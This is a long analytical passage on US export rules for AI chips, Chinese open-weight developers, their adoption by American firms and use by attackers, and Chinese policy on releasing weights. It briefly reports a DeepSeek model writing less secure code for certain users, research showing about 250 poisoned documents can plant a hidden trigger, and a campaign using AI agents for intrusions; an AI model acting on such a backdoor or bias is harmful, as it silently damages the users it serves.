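Chinese companies could not legally import Nvidia's most advanced chips, but for several years they rented time on them abroad. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and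 other Chinese companies.

American law seemed to allow this. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity, like remote use of software, was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls the new rule a significant policy shift. But BIS now maintains that a rule from October 2023 had already prohibited these arrangements, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

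The November rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced American chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed used in export rules. That is about 750 Nvidia H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also covers chips already installed abroad and access through an intermediary. If an operator refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

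The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion rule, which BIS had already declined to enforce. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get permission. BIS will consider requests case by case.

A limit of 750 H100s matters much more for a flagship model than for a smaller one. H100s do arithmetic at about the same speed as the H800s used to train V3, so a company using 750 of them could repeat that training in about five months. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take more than two and a half years. The rule adds up capacity across data centres only if they are linked, so a Chinese company might stay within it by renting several smaller, unconnected sites. These would be of little use for pretraining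 but could work for generating training examples or running experiments.

Enforcement depends on operators identifying their customers' real owners, and the rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient, but then issued the rule without it. Even so, companies began to react within days. The Business Times cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies worldwide, so a large contract there would need a licence too.

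### GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but had not done so by late that month. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the person said the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

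Moonshot may be more exposed because it rents its training computers and prefers overseas providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations said the company expected that losing all overseas access would stretch the usual six months between major releases to a year or more. The person estimated that K4 might then not appear until around mid-2027. Moonshot might not lose all access, since BIS can grant licences.

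These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the delays are mostly forecasts. If the accounts are right, the delays could substantially increase the lag. If a developer releases a model every T months, and each is g months behind the frontier at release, the developer's average lag is g + T/2. With g at four months, moving from a release every six months to one every twelve raises the average lag from seven months to ten. The increase would be larger if the delayed models were also further behind at release, and smaller if another Chinese developer released a good model in the meantime.

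Developers can also release smaller updates in the interval. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3, with the same number of parameters.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that he expects limits on distillation to slow these intermediate models first, because developers use other models' outputs in post-training. He expects limits on chips mainly to delay flagships, which need a new pretraining run. The distinction is useful, but Z.ai's autumn releases don't fit it neatly, because its intermediate model appeared while its flagship was late, partly because of safeguards against distillation. A flagship needs post-training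 too, and GLM-5.4's new design may have made up for some of the missing data.

### Efficiency and Huawei's chips

The main objection to chip controls is that Chinese developers have learned from scarcity to need fewer American chips. V3 was cheap to train for its time, and Z.ai claimed in July 2025 that GLM-4.5 could run on only eight H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. If GLM-5.4 really matches much larger models, Z.ai has found another way to save computing power.

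But American companies can adopt the same methods, as Amodei expected them to after V3, and they have more chips to use them on. Chinese companies also went to considerable trouble to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which they would not have done if they no longer needed them.

Replacing American chips would be a more lasting solution, but progress has been uneven. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's processors, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Huawei has tried to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system combines 384 chips and beat a leading 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. Global Times reports that Alibaba says it trained its next generation of Qwen on in-house chips. If those chips handled all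 of the pretraining and the model performs well in independent tests, it would be strong evidence that Chinese developers can manage without Nvidia.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, while Moonshot and Alibaba have relied more on overseas data centres. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether China's own systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Reliability matters as well as speed, because a failure can force thousands of chips to stop and restart from an earlier saved copy of the model.

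Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If Huawei's systems become good enough to train flagship models, American control over rented chips will have much less influence on when the next Chinese weights are released.

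## How many Chinese developers release frontier-class weights, and how independent they are

American limits on chips and distillation affect some Chinese developers more than others. The holdout argument works if just one of them publishes a comparable model, because anyone can then download it. Having many developers therefore makes the supply of Chinese weights more dependable, unless something could stop them all at once.

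### Which developers qualify

The count depends on what qualifies as frontier-class. A generous criterion is having published the weights of a model in the worldwide top 30 on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The table uses Arena's ranking for 9–15 November 2026 in front-end development (building web pages and the visible parts of apps). This is only one skill, but the ranking includes more Chinese developers than Arena's ranking for general conversation. The scores come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site.

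| Developer | Open model | Parameters | Licence | Arena score | Owner or main backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own | 1687 | Alibaba, Tencent and others |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3) | 1670 | Publicly traded |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 280 billion | Apache 2.0 (ERNIE 4.5) | 1668 | Publicly traded |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | under 2 trillion | MIT (R1) | 1664 | High-Flyer, a hedge fund |
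| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.6 Flash | under 2 trillion | MIT (MiMo-V2-Flash) | 1638 | Publicly traded |
| Tencent | Hy4 (weights promised) | 770 billion | Tencent's own (Hunyuan-A13B) | 1632 (preview) | Publicly traded |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | under 2 trillion | MIT | in the top 30 | Publicly traded; early backers include Alibaba and Tencent |
| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | 428 billion | MIT (M2) | outside the top 30 | Publicly traded; early backers include Alibaba and Tencent |

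Models in brackets are earlier ones from 2025, and the newer models' licences may differ. Alibaba's score is for Qwen 3.8 Max, its hosted version, which may differ from the published weights.

Six developers meet the criterion: Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai. Baidu is a recent addition. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model in November, presumably the one that qualifies. Tencent would be the seventh if it released the weights of Hy4. When it launched the model on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised the weights "in the coming days", and Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reports that the final version's weights were still not out a day later.

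MiniMax published the weights for M3.1 Flash on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026), but had no model in the top 30. It has also opened a GitHub page for a model called M4. The delivery company Meituan, the start-up StepFun and ByteDance publish weights too, and were also missing from the top 30. Meituan has models near or above a trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk notes, and StepFun publishes large models. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed but released a 36-billion-parameter model in 2025.

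The six scores are close. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Tencent's preview by 55 points, so it should win about 58% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first with 1838 points, should beat K3.1 Pro about 70% of the time.

### Licences

A developer can change the licence for its next model, but it would struggle to withdraw a licence it has already granted. The Apache 2.0 licence is explicitly irrevocable, and both it and the MIT licence allow other websites to keep offering a model after its developer has deleted it.

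Moonshot's licence has more conditions. It lets people use, alter and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but with two requirements, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The first requirement gives Moonshot some control over large hosting companies.

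Tencent has been stricter about where people can use its models. Its licence for Hunyuan-A13B excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. If Hy4 has similar terms, a German company would find it a poor substitute.

### Who drops out under a stricter criterion

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, is a broader measure. Its fifth version, published on 27 October, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Private questions or hidden answers account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train for.

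Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. If a frontier-class model had to score at least half that, the threshold would have been 29. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 46, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each scored 32, so at least those three developers would have qualified once Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No other model with public weights scored above 32. If the threshold were three-quarters of the leading score, or 43.5, only Moonshot would qualify. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai would fall short, and Baidu's small, cheap model would be unlikely to qualify.

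The count can also fall without any developer changing its policy, because the bars rise with the top score. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised that score to 65, while Moonshot's K3.1 Pro stood at 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware. The lower bar would then be 32.5, which DeepSeek and Z.ai would narrowly miss with their October scores, and the higher bar would be 48.75, which Moonshot would miss.

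Moonshot had closer Chinese rivals earlier in the year. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 in April, DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 52, and the leading American model at 60. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 at 60 in the summer. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, but these ties suggest that several developers can reach the top of the Chinese group.

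The recent weakness of Moonshot's rivals may be partly due to the choice of tests. The new index also widened the gap between the leading model and the best Chinese one from 3 points to 12. In Arena's general ranking for mid-November, models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within five points of one another, effectively a tie.

Even more Chinese developers release models below the frontier. Nanbeige, the AI team of the recruitment website BOSS Zhipin, released a model in November that runs on a laptop. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that it matched an Alibaba model of similar size, while Meta's Muse Glimmer scored 6. If the US restricted small models, there would therefore be many possible Chinese substitutes, including some from companies that are not mainly AI developers. At the top of the index, the substitute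 may depend on one company. If Moonshot had not published K3.1 Pro, the best public Chinese weights would have scored 32 instead of 46.

### Shared investors

Alibaba and Tencent have invested in several of the companies they compete with. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, and Tencent invested later that year. Both also backed Z.ai and MiniMax, and Tencent backed StepFun. Xiaomi and Meituan were early investors in Z.ai. Later funding rounds have probably changed the size of these stakes. DeepSeek began outside this network because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund.

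A large shareholder can influence a start-up's plans, particularly if it also supplies computing power. But a minority stake does not usually let an investor decide which models the company publishes. Alibaba also may not want Moonshot to stop releasing open models, because Alibaba's cloud business can earn money when other companies run them.

In November, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba launched its newest flagship without releasing the weights, as the journalists Ding and Anderson report. This is only one case, but it suggests that Moonshot does not automatically follow Alibaba's decisions.

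The stock market may be a stronger common influence than any single investor. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax* (2026) counts MiniMax among China's six "AI tigers", a nickname for its leading AI start-ups. Shareholders who want profits could press both companies to keep their best models for paying customers. If either company earned much more after doing so, other developers would have a reason to follow.

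### Borrowed designs and published methods

Chinese developers also use one another's research. One example is attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. With full attention, a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons in each layer, or 500 billion for a million tokens. Sparse attention reduces this number by comparing each token with only the most relevant earlier ones. If the model selects 2,000 for each token, it makes about 2 billion comparisons for the same text, plus a less compute-intensive calculation to choose them.

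DeepSeek published a method called DeepSeek sparse attention, usually abbreviated DSA, and Z.ai used it in GLM-5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Moonshot may have used it too. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by replacing some of Kimi K3's full-attention layers with sparse ones, and IT之家's *Day-0 支持* calls the new method DSA.

Other developers have produced their own designs. MiniMax introduced MiniMax Sparse Attention with its M3 model. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* describes K3's layers of Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot developed to handle long texts more efficiently. So several Chinese companies can do original research of this kind, though they also copy designs that work.

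Borrowing makes the supply of Chinese weights more dependable in the short term. A company that can copy DeepSeek's attention method needs less time and money to build a competitive model, so more companies can build one. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its research, Z.ai could still use what it had already learned. Under an MIT licence, it could also continue training DeepSeek's published weights.

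Over several years, however, borrowing could make the developers less independent. If DeepSeek stopped explaining its methods, they might all progress more slowly, and those that do little research themselves would slow the most. The six companies would then amount to fewer than six separate sources of progress.

### Chips and American models

The developers also share American suppliers but depend on them to different degrees. The November rule on remote access to chips is a serious problem for Moonshot, which rents most of its training capacity. The rule should matter less to DeepSeek if the company succeeds in moving to Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is rewriting its software for CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, the programming system that most AI developers use.

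Running a finished model without American chips is easier than training one without them. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip company, said it had K3.1 Pro working on its own processors two days after Moonshot published the weights. This helps Chinese hosting companies but is little evidence that Moonshot could have trained the model on those processors.

American models are another shared source. Anthropic has accused four of the six developers in the count (Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai) of distilling Claude. A reliable way for American companies to prevent distillation would affect all four at about the same time. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap between open models and the frontier could grow from 3–6 months to as many as 9.

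A shortage of chips or training data could delay or weaken all the developers' next models, but each developer would still be free to publish the models it had.

### One government

The Chinese government could stop all six developers from publishing weights. Its draft export controls would require licences for the weights of the largest and most capable models, whichever Chinese company made them. No investor or supplier has that much influence over all six.

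Several developers have already become more cautious within a few weeks of one another. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are weaker at offensive hacking, and link this to the government's proposal and other official signals. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training data, and Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking functions before releasing it.

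Developers may also hold back weights without official pressure if they see the same danger in releasing them. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for security checks in August, two months before the proposal. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

Moonshot's figures show that one developer's restraint can achieve little while others publish. On its own hacking test, xdev-bench-hard, the unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the problems and the published version solved 81%. But DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, whose weights were already public, solved 85.7%, according to Moonshot's results in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Because anyone who wanted a hacking tool could download DeepSeek's model instead, Moonshot's restriction reduced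 the best score available to them on this test by about five percentage points rather than 9.5.

The reduction was also limited. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, the test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 54.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If Moonshot's figures are right, the public release of K3.1 Pro still gave attackers a better tool for that task than GLM-5.3.

### The chance that at least one developer publishes

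A simple calculation shows why it matters whether developers decide separately. The probabilities here are illustrative and are not estimates. Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of publishing a frontier-class model next year, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If six developers each independently have a 50% chance of publishing their weights, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%. An American official would therefore be unwise to count on all six withholding their weights.

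Now suppose there is also a 40% chance that the state forbids all of them to publish. If v is the chance of that veto, the result becomes

(1 − v) × (1 − (1 − p)^n),

which is 0.6 × 0.984, or about 59%. The table shows how the number of developers changes the result.

| Developers | Chance that at least one publishes, no veto | With a 40% chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 52.5% |
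| 6 | 98.4% | 59.1% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 59.99% |

Doubling the number of developers from six to twelve adds less than one percentage point in the last column. With a 40% chance of a veto, the result cannot exceed 60%, however many developers there are. Reducing the chance of a veto to 20% would raise the result for six developers to about 79%.

Ownership links have a much smaller effect in this example. If Moonshot always did what Alibaba did, there would be five independent decisions instead of six, and the chance without a veto would fall only from 98.4% to 96.9%. If Z.ai also followed Alibaba, the chance would be 93.8%.

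Pressure short of a ban can matter much more. Suppose a permissive year and a cautious year are equally likely, and each developer publishes with a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Each company then has a 50% chance of publishing overall. The chance that at least one of the six publishes is almost 100% in a permissive year but only 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%, in a cautious one, which averages to about 73%. Official warnings or a general shift towards paid models could produce this pattern without a formal veto.

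The calculation also treats the six models as equally good, although their October index scores differ. If only K3.1 Pro is a close enough substitute for the American model, the first row applies, and Moonshot's decision matters a great deal. If a model at the level of GLM-5.3 or V4.1 Flash is enough, the holdout would continue even if Moonshot withdrew. Having several Chinese developers therefore protects well against one company changing its mind, provided its rivals are about as capable, but very little against a decision in Beijing that binds them all.

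## Who uses Chinese open weights when American ones are withheld

A dependable supply of Chinese weights defeats an American restriction only if the people affected by the restriction are willing to use them. Many businesses and developers already use Chinese weights, even though American companies have been free to publish their own. Attackers have used Chinese models too, but the evidence about attackers comes from a few cases.

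### Downloads and adapted models

Most figures on open-weight use come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on the site. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. A year earlier, the American total had been nearly twice the Chinese one. Alibaba's Qwen models made up more than four-fifths of the Chinese downloads.

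Broader counts give Qwen an even larger lead. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, cites Hugging Face figures of about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion when it includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope. CCPIT calls this larger figure a cumulative total, but Fortune (2026) describes it as six months of downloads, so it is hard to compare with other counts.

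Downloads can greatly overstate use, because automated systems request the same models repeatedly, especially small ones that are cheap to run. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of the site's all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion for only 1%. So few downloads involve the frontier-class models that a weight restriction would probably cover. Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove duplicates, which outsiders can't do with the public counts.

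Downloads can also understate use, because a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had few downloads, but by January it was receiving 27% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand measured on OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models.

Another measure is the number of derivatives, the new models people make by altering an existing one. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Someone who fine-tunes a model has usually done more with it than someone who downloads it. However, the count apparently includes more than 28,000 copies of Qwen that people only converted to another file format. Lambert and Brand leave such copies out and still find that the Chinese share of new derivatives rose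 from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Neither count includes models that companies adapt privately.

### Traffic, spending and research

OpenRouter's records are closer to actual use. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens its American users requested went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the House committees' November report, as cited by Uren. A month earlier, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in the top five places on the service worldwide.

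OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so they are probably more willing to switch than the average company. Its data may therefore exaggerate the Chinese share among companies that pay for hosted models. But the House committees warn that such data could also "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because it leaves out companies that run the weights themselves.

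Spending data look very different. Ramp, which handles business expenses, tracks its customers' spending on AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 6.1% of the customers that bought AI paid a platform offering open or Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic had 43.5% of the business market and OpenAI 39.7%, and Ramp's economist found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either.

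Price explains part of the difference. At the extreme, closed models cost 30 times as much per token as open ones. At that price, open models handling 60% of the tokens would receive only about 5% of the money. If closed models cost ten times as much, the share would be 13%. Chinese models can therefore do much of a company's AI work while making up a small share of its AI spending.

Scientists also rely heavily on Chinese weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* examined research papers from 2026 and found that 44% of those using a single model family used an open-weight one. About 60% of these used a Chinese family. Qwen appeared in 22% of the single-family papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9% and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%.

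### Why companies choose them

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. They attributed the widespread use to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they choose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

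Airbnb uses Qwen in customer support, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called the model "fast and cheap", according to Jones. The Information reports that Airbnb also uses OpenAI's newest models for the same customer service agent. Since Airbnb could have given OpenAI all of the work, its use of Qwen is fairly clear evidence that companies choose Chinese models for their price and speed even when American ones are available.

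Fortune (2026) reported in July that DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, said a Moonshot model was better and cheaper. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, built a model on Qwen to review documents, a task for which it had previously used Claude. Its technology chief told customers that companies don't need ever-larger models to get useful results.

Companies also use Chinese open weights because they can customise them, and the withholding of American weights matters more here. Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". The legal software company Harvey had built its product by customising closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then trained a new model on top of Kimi K3. Nolan reports Harvey's claim that the new model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey could have bought access to either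 American model, but it could not have retrained the weights on its own machines.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how these advantages reinforce one another. Low prices attract users, developers use those users' feedback and adapted versions to improve the models, and the better models attract more users. If this is right, a company that switches to Qwen because of an American restriction might not switch back when the restriction ends.

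### The American open models on offer

Americans publish a lot of open weights, so users who rely on Chinese models may do so out of preference rather than for lack of American ones. The table gives Lambert and Brand's counts of lifetime downloads, as of 23 May 2026, for the most popular Chinese and American model in each size class.

| Parameters | Leading Chinese model | Downloads | Leading American model | Downloads |
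|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | Gemma 3 1B | 36.5 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 million | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6 million |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8 million | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6 million | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3 million | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 million |
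| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B | 4.4 million | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 million |

An American model leads in four of the seven classes. Lifetime download totals favour older models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, over newer ones such as gpt-oss-120b, which was less than ten months old. To adjust for this, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at that age. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60. Among larger models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored nearly 10 after 90 days, while DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below 1. Users seem willing to choose an American open model when it suits them.

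The shortage of American open-weight models is mainly among the most capable ones. In July 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling, which has 952 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face (2026). Two days later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August, scored well below a Chinese model that runs on a laptop. Uren says the American open models are "just not as good as the Chinese ones". According to The AI Wire, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models.

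Chinese models therefore fill a gap for companies like Harvey that want to retrain a very capable model. American developers created that gap by voluntarily withholding their best weights. For routine work, price seems to matter more. Even Fable 5, which any business could use, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic.

The June order that made Anthropic switch off two hosted models is a possible exception. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of it, and R Street Institute says the company's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". But R Street also says GLM-5.2 costs roughly a fifth as much as leading American models, so it would be hard to tell which customers came because of the order.

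A legal restriction would affect people who now prefer gpt-oss or Gemma, but probably gradually. They could keep running their existing copies, and open models stay in use for a long time. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022, and none from 2026. A ban on new American releases would push these users towards Chinese models as their old ones became inadequate. Those who need only a small model might not switch for years.

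### Hardware, compliance and trust

Few companies have the processors to run the largest Chinese models, so switching to them is harder than it looks from the download figures. Volunteers have made compressed copies that need less memory but usually perform somewhat worse. Most businesses will probably rent access instead. Moonshot was in early talks in August with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the resulting revenue, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises. A deal would make K3 much easier for American companies to use and easier for the US government to restrict.

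A company may also have legal or political reasons to avoid Chinese models. Bans on government use affect contractors, and Cursor has told Congress that it may phase the models out even though no law requires it to. War on the Rocks points out that Chinese developers are subject to the National Intelligence Law, which lets the state require them to help with intelligence work. Companies that run the weights themselves must still consider hidden faults.

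In testimony to the same congressional commission, Lohn (2026) cited a study by the security company CrowdStrike in which a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Lohn also cited American research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. DoorDash tries to limit such risks by treating everything a model produces or proposes to do as untrusted. That takes staff and money, which reduces the saving from a cheaper model.

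### Attackers

These frictions deter a criminal less than a bank. Ding and Anderson report that DeepSeek's open-weight models have proved particularly popular with hackers.

The best-documented campaign began on 17 October 2026 and lasted 11 days. A Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the group operated inside nine of the organisations. The group used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model tools and divides an intrusion into tasks, and relied mostly on a DeepSeek model to run it. A person chose the targets and gave instructions at important points.

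The attacker who broke into South Korean banks and other financial institutions a few weeks earlier also used ARTEX. The House committees call those breaches an early warning. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably an individual in China with no confirmed link to the state. Google's researchers have seen several groups using the program since late August, including criminals who extort money.

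These cases show that attackers use Chinese models in real operations, but they don't show what the attackers would have done without them. They might have used an American open model such as gpt-oss, which was free to download and had beaten DeepSeek's V3.1 on both of CAISI's hacking tests in 2025. Since they used DeepSeek even though gpt-oss was available, withdrawing gpt-oss would probably have made no difference to them. It is less clear what they would have done if an American company had published a much stronger model.

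Vapor Panda might also have used a closed service. ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the group used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. An American company could have closed the group's account, if it had noticed. The group may have run DeepSeek's weights itself or paid for a hosted version. If the model was hosted, the attack would be evidence about the safeguards on that service, but little evidence of the danger of publishing weights.

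Cost may also have influenced the choice. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost about $14,000 at the roughly $10 per million tokens that Nolan gives for Fable 5, and $210 at the $0.15 per million that Z.ai charges for input to GLM-5.3-Flash.

Vapor Panda could have attacked some of its targets without AI. CrowdStrike found the techniques familiar, but it had not seen the group use AI before, and the group's list of targets grew when it did. The model probably helped mainly by letting a few people attack many more organisations at once. A Google researcher called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human control.

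The known attackers also seem to be mostly Chinese speakers, and may find Chinese models more convenient than criminals in other countries would. Investigators learn most about attackers who leave records. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's instructions, but an attacker who runs a model on their own computer might leave no sign of which one they used.

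## What the Chinese state has said and done about open release

Only the Chinese government could stop all the country's leading developers from publishing weights. For years it publicly favoured open release. Then, in October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring developers to get a licence to export the weights of their largest and most capable models. It also promised to grant the licence more or less automatically when a developer makes the weights public.

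### Central policy, local money and company decisions

Beijing encouraged open source in general terms before Chinese companies had any large models to publish. In the five-year plan for 2021–2025, the first to mention open source, the government urged companies to open their software code and hardware designs. The legislature approved the plan in March 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have been a plan for open-weight language models.

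Chinese developers built those models while rushing to catch up. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, describes two shocks in late 2022, the US restrictions on exports of advanced chips and, a month later, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, which had adopted a national AI plan five years earlier. Many Chinese developers then started from Meta's Llama, whose weights they could download, so open release in China began partly with American open weights.

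The State Council, China's cabinet, endorsed open release in August 2025 in a policy called "AI Plus". Most of the policy is about spreading AI through industry, public services and research. One passage supports open-source communities for models, tools and datasets, and calls for open-source projects with international influence. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff evaluations. The policy does not require any company to publish weights, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were already publishing theirs.

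Local governments provide more of the money. Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities give AI companies vouchers that pay part of their computing costs, and some cities reward open-source projects directly. The vouchers are worth the same to a company whether or not it releases its models openly, so they probably do more to increase the number of Chinese models than to affect how companies release them.

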